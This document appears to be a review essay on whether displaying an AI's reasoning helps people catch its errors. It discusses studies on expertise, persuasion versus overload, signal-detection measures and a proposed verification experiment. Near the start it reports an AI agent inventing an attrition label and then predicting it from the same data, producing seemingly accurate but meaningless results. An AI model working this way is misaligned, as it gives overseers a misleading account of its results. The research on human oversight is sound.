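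The agent tended to fill the gap by making up a label for which employees had left, then predicting that label from the same information it had used to create it, which made the result meaningless. For example, if it had labelled everyone who sent few emails as having left, then used the number of emails to predict who had left, the model would appear almost perfectly accurate even if it couldn't predict who really leaves.

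Fifteen participants got as far as building a model. Eleven of the models contained this flaw, and none of the people who built them noticed it. These 11 people were four of the six experts who had built a model (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%). The groups were so small that if one more expert had missed the flaw, the experts' rate would have been higher than the novices'. Ma and colleagues also measured expertise by asking people about their own experience and confidence, not by testing them.

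Experts differed widely in how they reviewed the agent's work. Four of the eight questioned its methods and gave it critical guidance, which no novice did. But three of the others reviewed the work only superficially. One experienced data scientist handed the task to three more agents, chose not to look at their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before he could review the result. A shorter display might not have helped him, because he had decided not to read the reasoning.

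One novice, a designer, kept reading the agent's output even though she said she could not understand it or pick out problems. More detail did not help her judge it. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22% on questions about the analysis they had just produced, but three of the eight experts scored zero.

Participants then reviewed another analysis, which contained deliberate flaws, without help from AI. They noticed some kinds of flaws much more often than others. The text openly stated that the analysis left out employees who did not use a certain tool, and 70% of participants objected to this. Nobody noticed a mismatch between a result and its interpretation, where the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean although the reported correlations were practically zero (about −0.005).

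A reader can catch that error only by comparing the number with the sentence, so we would expect overloaded experts to miss it. But the novices missed it too, and Ma and colleagues did not vary the length of the analysis. The experts may have had too much to keep in mind, or they may never have thought to make the comparison.

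## Does showing more of the reasoning help people find its errors?

Extra material on a screen can help people find errors even when it repeats what they already know. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), undergraduates checked AI solutions to grade-school maths problems. Those who saw an interactive display with a summary of the problem caught more mistakes than those who saw plain text. This is evidence against the view that skilled checkers do best with the simplest display, although the experiment changed the layout of the reasoning more than the amount.

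### Undergraduates and grade-school maths

Each of the 125 students judged ten solutions in one of four formats and named the faulty step in any they rejected. One problem asked for the floor area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The answer is 50, but a wrong solution might correctly find 60 × 120 = 7,200 square inches, then divide by 12 instead of 144 and report 600. The solutions had four to seven steps each, and the researchers chose wrong ones that together covered nine kinds of error, including slips in calculation, faulty unit conversions and missing steps.

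In the plain format, students read the problem, the steps and the answer as ordinary text. The other three put the problem on the left, with a short summary of its quantities underneath, and the reasoning on the right. Each quantity kept the same colour wherever it appeared. These formats showed the reasoning as highlighted text, lines resembling computer code, or a graph that linked each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

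| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step correctly named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Participants were significantly better at judging answers and locating errors with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The time they took did not differ significantly.

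The students were experts in the narrow sense that most teaching experiments use. All had taken mathematics beyond high school, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results mainly concern people who understand the material. These students didn't need a summary stating that the tiles are 6 inches wide, because the problem already gave the width. If reading redundant material used up working memory they needed for checking, the formats with the summary should have made them less accurate, or at least slower, but the students were neither.

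But the summary came with several other changes, so it may have done slight harm that the panels and colours outweighed. The results count against the simple rule that fluent people need as little on the screen as possible, but they are compatible with the wider cognitive load theory, which also predicts that people will do better when they don't have to search a page for related information. All four formats contained the same reasoning steps, so the experiment can't show what happens when a designer removes some.

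### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, which is higher than the average for any format. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to cover all nine kinds of error without tiring the students, but it makes the verdicts hard to interpret.

Suppose students with plain text wrongly rejected 20% of correct solutions, and students with the graph wrongly rejected 40%. To match the accuracies in the table, the two groups would need to have rejected about 73% and 88% of wrong solutions. Sensitivity (d′) would then be 1.45 in both groups, and the graph would only have made students more willing to reject solutions. The 20% and 40% are invented, but the experiment could not measure the real rates precisely because each student judged only one correct solution, which gives about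 31 such verdicts per format.

The share of correctly named steps rose from 66.1% with plain text to 85.2% with the graph. This makes it less likely that the graph only made students more ready to say something was wrong, because they couldn't identify the wrong step from general suspicion alone. Some students may have had a correct hunch about a step and needed only a push to act on it, but the graph probably also made errors easier to see.

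Zhou and colleagues report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the overall comparisons of verdicts, localization and time. At least two of the three are probably copying errors, because three different outcomes would hardly ever produce identical values. The result is especially doubtful for time, where averages differed by at most seven seconds and individual times varied widely. The advantage over plain text doesn't depend on the repeated number, because the comparisons between pairs of formats have their own figures.

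The experiment had no novices, such as children still learning to solve these problems. The interactive formats might have helped children even more, which would mean the benefit shrinks with expertise, or they might have helped children less. The experiment also had no group that saw only the answer, so it can't show whether plain steps were better than no steps.

### Six versions of one answer

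In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people output from GPT-5, a 2025 language model, in six formats, including a direct answer. They recruited the participants through announcements in university classes. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents, and the researchers planted errors in some of the output.

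| Format | What participants saw | False alarms on sound reasoning | Faulty step correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer from a prompt that did not ask for reasoning | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | One chain of steps | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority chain | One chain, with a score for agreement among five attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 19.2% | 57.1% |
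| Sub-questions | Smaller questions, answered in turn | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | A general method, then its use on this problem | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants did better with plain steps than with a direct answer on both measures, which favours showing some reasoning over none. Plans and templates added structure without any apparent benefit.

Both conclusions are weaker than they look from the percentages. A direct answer gives a checker little to point to, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their localization test suits that format poorly. False alarms are a fairer comparison, but the percentages are consistent with two false alarms in 26 verdicts with plain steps and three in 24 with direct answers. One more false alarm with plain steps would have removed most of the difference. Participants also judged a single problem in all six formats, so anyone who noticed that two versions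 disagreed could infer that at least one was wrong.

Plain text did worst in Zhou and colleagues' experiment but best in Lim and colleagues', perhaps because the two teams added different things to it. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps and made them easier to match to the problem. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, which changed the reasoning itself and gave participants more kinds of text to inspect. A plan such as "find the area in square inches, then convert it" takes time to read but doesn't contain the calculation that could go wrong.

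Neither team varied length alone. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) comes closer, because separate groups saw the model DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or verifiably correct reasoning. Summaries got better ratings than raw reasoning, but the ratings measured how easy the reasoning was to understand and how much effort it took, which may have little to do with finding errors. A summary can be easy to follow because it leaves out the confusing step where the reasoning failed.

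### Whether the explanation makes checking easier

The amount of reasoning shown may matter less than whether people can use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2024) argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation. In most of the studies they reviewed of people making decisions with AI advice, explanations did not help the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The clear exceptions, they say, were studies in which people could use the explanation to check the answer.

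Their main example is a maze. An AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the user has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, she would have to solve the maze herself or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The drawing can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

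Fok and Weld also describe two variations on the maze example. If the AI draws only 90% of the path, they expect the user to benefit anyway, because she can easily fill in the rest. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest, one complete path doesn't help much, because the user also needs to see the other two for comparison. How much the AI needs to show therefore depends on the question.

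Expertise affects whether showing more reasoning helps, because a checker needs to know what a correct solution looks like. Someone who doesn't know that walls block the way can't check a maze solution, however carefully the AI draws the path. Experts can often fill larger gaps in the reasoning than novices can, which supports showing them less, but only where filling a gap is easier than reading the omitted steps.

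One of Fok and Weld's numerical examples happens to produce a shrinking benefit. An AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. They accept those answers and identify the remaining images themselves. If the AI is right in a proportion a of cases, a person working alone is right in a proportion s, and their successes are independent, then:

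accuracy together = a + (1 − a)s

gain over working alone = a(1 − s)

In this example, explanations raise the accuracy of a person who is right 50% of the time alone to 55%, and of a person who is right 80% of the time to 82%. The gain shrinks as skill grows, but it can't fall below zero. Explanations could make experts worse only through something the example leaves out, such as a mistake in the checking itself.

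Later studies support part of the argument. In Zhou and colleagues' study, students found more errors when the layout made the same steps easier to check. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld and, drawing on other research, add that people verify only when it takes little enough effort.

Giving people a way to check an AI's answer may not change how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the claims in an AI's answer about research papers alongside the evidence for them. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one (p = 0.015), but their reliance on it did not change significantly (p = 0.313). With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Still, Fok and Weld's condition looks necessary but not sufficient, because people who can check an answer may not do so, or may not act on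 what they find.

### Five hidden steps out of eight

Suppose a designer hides five of the eight steps in an AI's solution because experts would find them obvious. If the solution contains one error, and it is equally likely to be in any step, there is a 62.5% chance that it is in a hidden one. An expert can catch an error in a hidden step only by redoing the hidden work or testing the answer.

The expert might check the three remaining steps more carefully now that she has less to read. Say she catches 80% of errors when she sees all eight steps, and 95% of errors in the visible steps when she sees three. The share of all errors she catches with the short display is:

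0.375 × 0.95 + 0.625 × h

Here h is the share of hidden errors that she catches by other means. If h is zero, she catches about 36% of all errors instead of 80%. To get back to 80%, she has to catch 71% of the hidden errors. Even if she caught every error in the visible steps, she would still have to catch 68% of the hidden ones.

An obvious step is probably less likely to contain an error than a difficult one, so hiding it is safer. The table repeats the calculation assuming that difficult steps are either three or ten times as likely to be wrong as obvious ones.

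| Error rate of a difficult step compared with an obvious one | Errors in hidden steps | Caught from visible steps alone | Hidden errors she must catch to match the full display |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 62.5% | 36% | 71% |
| Three times as high | 35.7% | 61% | 53% |
| Ten times as high | 14.3% | 81% | None |

In the last row, the short display is slightly better even if the expert never catches a hidden error. The case for showing experts less therefore depends on how often the AI makes mistakes in steps that experts find obvious, and on how much better experts check the rest when those steps are hidden. An organisation could estimate both. The percentages are invented and leave out false alarms, which might become rarer if experts had fewer steps to object to.

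Some hidden errors are also easier to detect from the final answer than others. The bathroom solution that divides by 12 gives 600 square feet, and an expert who never sees the division may still notice that 200 small tiles could not cover such a large floor. A wrong assumption can be harder to spot. If a hidden step in a budget treats a pre-tax price as including tax, every later figure can look reasonable.

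A checker may not notice that something is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one AI judgment about a moral situation, with an image and a chain of reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. Some chains were sound, while others left out a critical step, contradicted themselves or contained invented details.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Approximate d′ |
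|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Critical step missing | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

People seem to have been about half as sensitive to a missing step as to the other two flaws, judging by d′ values calculated here from the percentages. Gaps may be easier to notice in arithmetic, since moral arguments rarely have a fixed list of required steps. The gap in Park and colleagues' experiment was a flaw in the reasoning, but a shortened display leaves steps out on purpose, so the checker can't tell whether the designer hid a step or the AI never took it. Marking each hidden step would at least show her where to look.

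### Friction and lost accuracy

Some experts do say they want less detail. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who regularly used AI systems at work, including six doctors. In the medical interviews, experts wanted brief signals that could quickly support or challenge their own judgment, while less experienced doctors wanted fuller reasons they could learn from. Lee and colleagues conclude that experts may find that detailed explanations get in their way, and that trainees may find short ones insufficient.

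This resembles the expertise reversal effect, but the interviews recorded what people wanted, not how accurate their diagnoses were. The published support for the contrast is also thin, coming mainly from a 46-year-old radiologist who objected that the system showed everyone the same thing and a 26-year-old doctor who remembered the tools as too opaque to help her when she was training.

The radiologist wanted a different kind of additional information, a warning when the angle of a scan or the thickness of its slices might make the result unreliable. Several participants also wanted to know which alternatives the system had considered. Neither would be redundant for an expert, who can't learn from medical training how well a particular AI handles a particular scan.

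Experienced workers elsewhere in the study complained of too little explanation. Bankers had to tell customers why an automated system had refused them a loan, but a 47-year-old branch manager said the system left staff uninformed. A short display saved him reading time but gave him no reasons to pass on to customers for a decision he had not made.

Extra reasoning that only slows experts down calls for a different decision from extra reasoning that makes them less accurate. Suppose that reading the full reasoning takes an expert 30 seconds longer per answer, one answer in twenty is wrong, and the reasoning lets her catch an extra 10% of the wrong ones. She then catches one more error for every 200 answers, which takes her 100 more minutes. A hospital might gladly spend that time to catch a missed tumour, but a shop checking product descriptions would not. If the extra reasoning also made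 the expert less accurate, neither would have any reason to show it.

Friction can make experts less accurate if they get irritated and stop reading. But Fok and Weld discuss measures that make people think harder before they accept an AI's advice, and note that these can improve accuracy while making people slower and less satisfied.

People's preferences are an unreliable guide to which of these is happening. In Lim and colleagues' study, slightly more participants chose the plan-first format as their overall favourite than chose plain steps (26% against 22%), although participants located fewer errors and gave more false alarms with the plan-first format. They also voted the sub-question format the best for locating errors. It came second on that measure but produced the most false alarms of the six formats.

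### Opening steps on request

A display could start with a short version of the reasoning and let the expert open any step she wants to inspect. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) suggests letting users expand or collapse branches of an AI's reasoning and showing abbreviated reasoning for routine decisions. This would suit someone who is an expert on some lines of an answer and a novice on others, because she could open only the unfamiliar ones.

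It would also suit people who check in different ways, since no single short version would serve all of them. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. Some looked first at the AI's plan, others at its key assumptions and results, and others for repetition that might mean the model was struggling. Several found long reasoning repetitive and badly organised.

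An expert has to choose which steps to open before she knows where the error is. In the eight-step example with equal error rates, she had to catch 71% of hidden errors to match the full display. If she catches 95% of errors in the steps she opens and none in the steps she leaves closed, she needs to open the faulty step about 75% of the time. With no clue where to look, she would have to open nearly four of the five hidden steps, which saves her little reading.

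Automatic warnings might show people where to look for errors. Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a system that checks an AI's reasoning step by step and marks suspicious steps in red. Users can read an overview and section summaries, trace which later steps depend on a suspicious one, and check the original text. In a test on 13 chains of reasoning, ReasonDiag caught about 80% of the faulty steps, but only about 31% of its warnings were correct, so users would have to dismiss more than two false warnings for every correct one.

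An 80% detection rate would be just enough for the eight-step example, if the expert opened every marked step and the system matched that rate there. The errors it missed could become harder to catch, because an expert who gets used to the warnings may assume that an unmarked step is safe.

Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two problems and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. The study had no plain-text comparison, so these ratings don't show that the system made people more accurate. One session illustrates how opening steps on request can work. A mathematics student was checking a 97-step calculation by an AI. She first looked at which kinds of step had the most marked errors and, after some exploring, narrowed her attention to the plan, the results and the final answer. A red outline showed that the answer depended on an earlier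 mistake, and she traced it back to a step where the AI had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

Another user examined an AI's reasoning about a baseball player's statistics. The AI first gave a figure it said it was unsure of, then repeated it in later steps as established, without any new evidence. A summary based on the later steps would have left out the doubt. He noticed the change because he could return to the earlier text.

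Zhou and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring whether showing more of the reasoning helps people find errors. Their interactive text and graph revealed one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back, and students found more errors with them than with plain text. But the buttons controlled the pace and did not hide steps students didn't need. The code-like format did about as well without revealing its steps one by one, so the pacing may not have caused the improvement.

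Opening each step also takes effort. Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often require more time and work than static ones. An expert who finds detail irritating may leave every step closed, and so see no more of the reasoning than if the display had hidden it.

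## Can displayed reasoning harm judgment by persuading and not by overloading?

An explanation can mislead an expert who understands it easily. In a field experiment with 228 people who screened proposals for an innovation competition, written reasons made an AI's recommendations more persuasive without making decisions more accurate. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way. So if experts judge worse after reading an AI's reasoning, the cause may be persuasion rather than redundant guidance.

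Suppose an AI tells a lawyer that a contract clause is enforceable. Ten pages of reasoning may overload her, so that she has lost track of a definition on page one when she needs it on page nine. One well-written paragraph may instead persuade her. She may understand it perfectly, think it sounds like a competent colleague, and approve the clause without looking up the case it cites. Shortening the text would do little to prevent this.

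Displayed reasoning that overloads a reader should lower her sensitivity (d′), which is her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the reasoning persuades her instead, it should raise her criterion (c) for calling an answer wrong, so she accepts more of both right and wrong answers. It can persuade novices in this way as easily as experts.

### A hundred answers

Imagine a checker who judges 100 AI answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. All the numbers in this example are invented. When she sees only the answers, she rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones:

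d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.25) = 0.524 + 0.674 ≈ 1.20

c = −[0.524 − 0.674]/2 ≈ 0.08

Now she also sees the AI's reasoning. If it persuades her but leaves d′ unchanged, she might reject only 10% of the right answers, and would then reject about 47% of the wrong ones. If it overloads her instead, d′ might fall to 0.60 while c stays the same.

| What she sees | Errors caught (of 20) | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
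|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 14 | 60 | 74 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Reasoning that persuades her | 9 | 72 | 81 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning that overloads her | 12 | 52 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Persuasion makes her more accurate overall, although she misses about 11 errors instead of six. Most of the answers are right, so the additional ones she accepts are usually right too. If she accepted everything, she would score 80, more than she did with the answers alone, but catch no errors. An employer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reasoning had helped her. If half of the answers had been wrong, the same rates of accepting right and wrong answers would have lowered her accuracy from about 73% to 68%.

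Her false alarms distinguish persuasion from overload. Persuasion cuts the number of right answers she rejects from 20 to eight, while overload raises it to 28. The number of errors she catches falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Overload therefore leaves her worse off on both kinds of answer. Persuasion leads her to make 12 fewer false alarms but about five more misses, so it leaves her worse off only if a miss does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it probably would in a hospital.

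### A reversal without redundancy

Persuasion can even produce what looks like a full reversal. Suppose a novice and an expert each judge 100 answers in the same proportions. The novice has a d′ of 0.5 and an initial criterion (c) of 0, while the expert has a d′ of 2.0 and an initial criterion of 0.7. The AI's reasoning persuades them equally, raising c by 1.0 without changing d′.

| Checker | Correct verdicts, answer only | Correct verdicts, with reasoning | Errors caught, answer only | Errors caught, with reasoning |
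|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60 | 76 | 12 | 5 |
| Expert | 89 | 85 | 12 | 5 |

The novice had been rejecting 40% of the right answers, so becoming more willing to accept answers saved her from many mistakes. The expert had been rejecting only about 4% of them and had little to gain. The reasoning therefore raised the novice's accuracy and lowered the expert's, but nothing in the example was redundant for the expert, and neither person's working memory was strained. Both also became equally bad at catching errors.

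### Screening proposals

The field experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects that tackle social problems. 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a health competition should go on to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

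Some criteria were objective, so screeners could check them against facts, and others were subjective. When the AI recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI recommended passing an entry or failing it on objective grounds.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer. A screener can look up whether an entry meets a factual requirement, but has nothing to look up when the AI calls an idea unoriginal. Overload explains the difference less well, unless the rationales on subjective points were much longer or harder to follow.

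Mouse-tracking data also suggest this. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when they had a rationale to read. However, they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

Adding rationales to the AI's recommendations did not improve decisions. A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that across 3,002 decisions, people did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but no better with rationales than with bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The versions therefore differ on whether AI with a rationale is better than no AI.

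The kinds of mistake are more informative than the overall quality. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, the researchers used the verdicts of four human experts as their standard. When the AI recommended rejection, rationales led screeners to advance fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but also to reject substantially more that the experts would have advanced.

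In verification terms, a screener who follows the AI in rejecting a proposal accepts a right answer if the proposal is weak and a wrong answer if it is good. The rationales increased both kinds of acceptance, as a higher c would. We would need the underlying rates to tell whether d′ stayed the same. Correctness is also less clear-cut here than in a maths problem, since a "wrong" recommendation is one that four experts disagreed with, often on a matter of opinion.

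Expertise made no clear difference. Lane and colleagues found consistent effects for experts and non-experts. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper, also reports that rationales influenced subjective judgments at all levels of expertise. If the expertise reversal effect were at work, the rationales should have affected the two groups differently.

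But the test of expertise was crude, because it counted anyone who worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve as an expert. A sponsor may know no more about health care than a community screener does. The tutoring study had a similar weakness and a similar result. Written reasoning made both tutors and other people more willing to accept the AI's verdicts, and d′ fell only slightly.

Load may still have played some part. The working paper by Lane and Boussioux (2025), also titled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, links reliance on the rationales to high cognitive load. A screener with many proposals may rely on a fluent rationale because checking it would take too much effort. Load would then raise c rather than lower d′. This would still not be an expertise reversal, because the load would come from the work itself and affect novices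 at least as much.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people, in four groups of 40, to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. After reading a short description of each style, participants classified 12 images with or without help from GPT-4o, and six more without any help.

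The AI's classification was always right. One group also saw a correct explanation of up to three sentences, and another saw an explanation that did not fit the answer, such as one that attributed Art Deco features to an Art Nouveau building.

| Help with the first 12 images | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help | Rated cognitive load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 35.4% |
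| AI answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 28.8% |
| AI answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 28.3% |
| AI answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 33.6% |

People shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly worse than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.293). The incorrect-explanation group also overrode the AI more often. Because the AI's answers were always right, these overrides were under-reliance, although Spitzer and colleagues take them as a sign of over-reliance.

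It is more striking that the false explanations seldom put people off. Participants accepted the answer 86% of the time, although they could click a button to reopen the descriptions of the styles and see that the explanation did not match. They were right to accept the answer, but anyone who also had to vouch for the reasoning should have rejected all of it.

Participants seem to have remembered some of the false reasons. When they later described the three styles in their own words, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046). Their accuracy on the last six images was also nine points lower than that of participants who had seen correct explanations, although the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.085). A checker who picks up false beliefs this way could become worse at judging later answers,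 even if she judges the current one correctly.

The load ratings give little support to the idea that extra text is itself a burden. Participants who read correct explanations rated the load about the same as those who read none. Those who read incorrect explanations rated it about five points higher, perhaps because they tried to reconcile the explanations with the picture. But the explanations were only three sentences long, and the correct ones were probably not redundant for these participants, who were novices.

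As in the X-ray study, the advice was never wrong, so the results don't show whether correct explanations improved people's judgment or only made them more trusting. The explanations lowered the rate at which people rejected right answers from 12.1% to 7.5%. Suppose the AI had made errors, and people who saw only the answer had caught half of them. If explanations only made people more trusting (raised c), and those for wrong answers were equally convincing, people who saw them would have caught about 39% of the errors.

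### What happens when the AI is wrong

SmarterArticles' blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave a number for its confidence instead. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". Their August 2026 revision no longer used the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences between their four kinds of support fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

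That comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because people who saw a low confidence number had a sign that the answer might be wrong, and the others didn't. We also can't distinguish persuasion from overload using the catch rate alone.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a smaller effect but gives more of the information needed to interpret it. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 33%. When the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall improvement must therefore have come mainly from cases where the advice was right. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

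A checker may also pay less attention to the evidence because she has an explanation to read. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that when AI advice about a shift plan came with an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They did not accept significantly more advice or become more confident, so the study doesn't show that the explanation persuaded them. But someone who looks at less of the evidence should find it harder to recognise a bad recommendation, which would lower d′. A fall in d′ is therefore not proof of overload, because reduced attention to the evidence could cause it even when working memory is not overloaded.

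Explanations can also make people more likely to reject an AI's recommendation. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode an AI's recommendation 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant features, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

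Hiding the reasoning would not remove persuasion, because a bare answer can also persuade. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI gave wrong advice on. People with access to the AI almost never declined and were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

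### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations can instead reduce overreliance on AI when they make an error easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of accepting it. When reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither, but more will check the answer if reading the explanation takes much less work.

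They tested this in a series of experiments with mazes. In the first, 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other half also saw its path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On the small and medium mazes, people accepted as many wrong suggestions with the path as without it. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, the path reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the medium mazes too, so the benefit began at a larger size than their theory predicted.

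The gain on the large mazes was probably in sensitivity. Four out of five suggestions were right, so people who had only become more suspicious would usually have lost more by rejecting right suggestions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. But a little more suspicion could by itself have improved accuracy for people who had previously accepted almost everything.

In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when explanations were easier to check, and it also fell when people earned more for correct answers. One of the harder explanations listed the moves in words, such as "left, up, right, up", which the reader had to trace on the maze. The paragraphs of reasoning that AI systems usually produce are closer to this list than to a line drawn through the maze. Easier checking may also explain why Zhou and colleagues' students found more errors when the layout linked each quantity to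 its source.

None of the participants needed special knowledge, but a problem's difficulty depends on who has to solve it. An expert can often solve a problem as quickly as she can read an explanation of it. She is then like a participant with a small maze, for whom seeing the path made no difference to over-reliance. The theory therefore predicts that an explanation's benefit shrinks with expertise, because it saves the expert no effort, but not that the explanation makes her judgment worse, as a full reversal would require.

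The mazes were also a favourable case for explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a mistake that non-experts could see, such as a line crossing a wall. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and a reader who finds no mistake in the explanation may take that as a reason to accept the answer.

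## What experiment would show whether the reversal holds for verification?

The experiment would ask people with high and low knowledge of a task to judge AI answers, some right and some wrong, while seeing different amounts of the AI's reasoning. The tutoring study by Chen, Li and colleagues came close to this design, but its tutors were no better at the task than the other participants.

### The problems and the displays

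The problems need several steps and a definite answer, and there should be no quick way to test that answer. The coat problem would not do, because a checker can start from the answer and work forward. This one is harder to test:

One person in 100 has a disease. A test detects it in 90% of the people who have it, but also gives a positive result to 5% of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

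1. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 9,900 do not.
2. The test detects 90% of the 100, which is 90 people.
3. It wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of the 9,900, which is 495 people.
4. In total, 90 + 495 = 585 people test positive.
5. The chance is 90 ÷ 585.
6. That is about 15%.

One group would see only "about 15%", a second the last three lines, and a third all six lines. The wording and layout should stay the same, with a mark wherever a shorter version omits lines. Participants should be randomly assigned to the groups, and every group should judge the same answers.

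### Measuring what each person knows

A week earlier, everyone would solve ten problems of this kind without help. Those who got at least eight right would form the high-knowledge group, and those who got at most three right the low-knowledge group. This measures expertise in the task itself, so a statistics student could count as an expert and a doctor as a novice. Researchers who study reliance on AI rarely measure expertise this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that most used self-reported expertise.

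The pretest can't show which lines are redundant for a given person, so the researchers would also test each step separately. For step 3, they might ask how many of 9,900 healthy people would get a false positive if the rate were 5%. If someone answers three such questions correctly within a time limit, that step is redundant for her whenever the AI gets it right. The same display will contain more redundant lines for some people than for others, so the researchers can check whether people judge the AI's answers less accurately when more of the lines are redundant for them.

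Errors should occur in both familiar and unfamiliar steps. A familiar-step error could be writing 4,950 instead of 495 in step 3, which changes the answer to about 2%. Most of the high-knowledge group could have done that step themselves. For steps unfamiliar even to them, some problems could involve two tests that tend to fail on the same patients. If the AI wrongly multiplied the two failure rates, many good students might not notice. Because everyone judges the same answers, the researchers can classify each error afterwards, for each participant, by whether they had passed that step. Every error should change the final answer, so that nobody has to decide how to treat a right answer with faulty reasoning.

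In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. This helps researchers identify reliance, since agreement alone does not show it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. A person may accept an answer because she had already reached it. But solving the problem first would give every participant steps to compare with the AI's, including those who were supposed to see only an answer. For this experiment, it would be better to let people judge the AI's answer straight away and use the pretest to estimate how well they do alone.

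### How many answers should be wrong?

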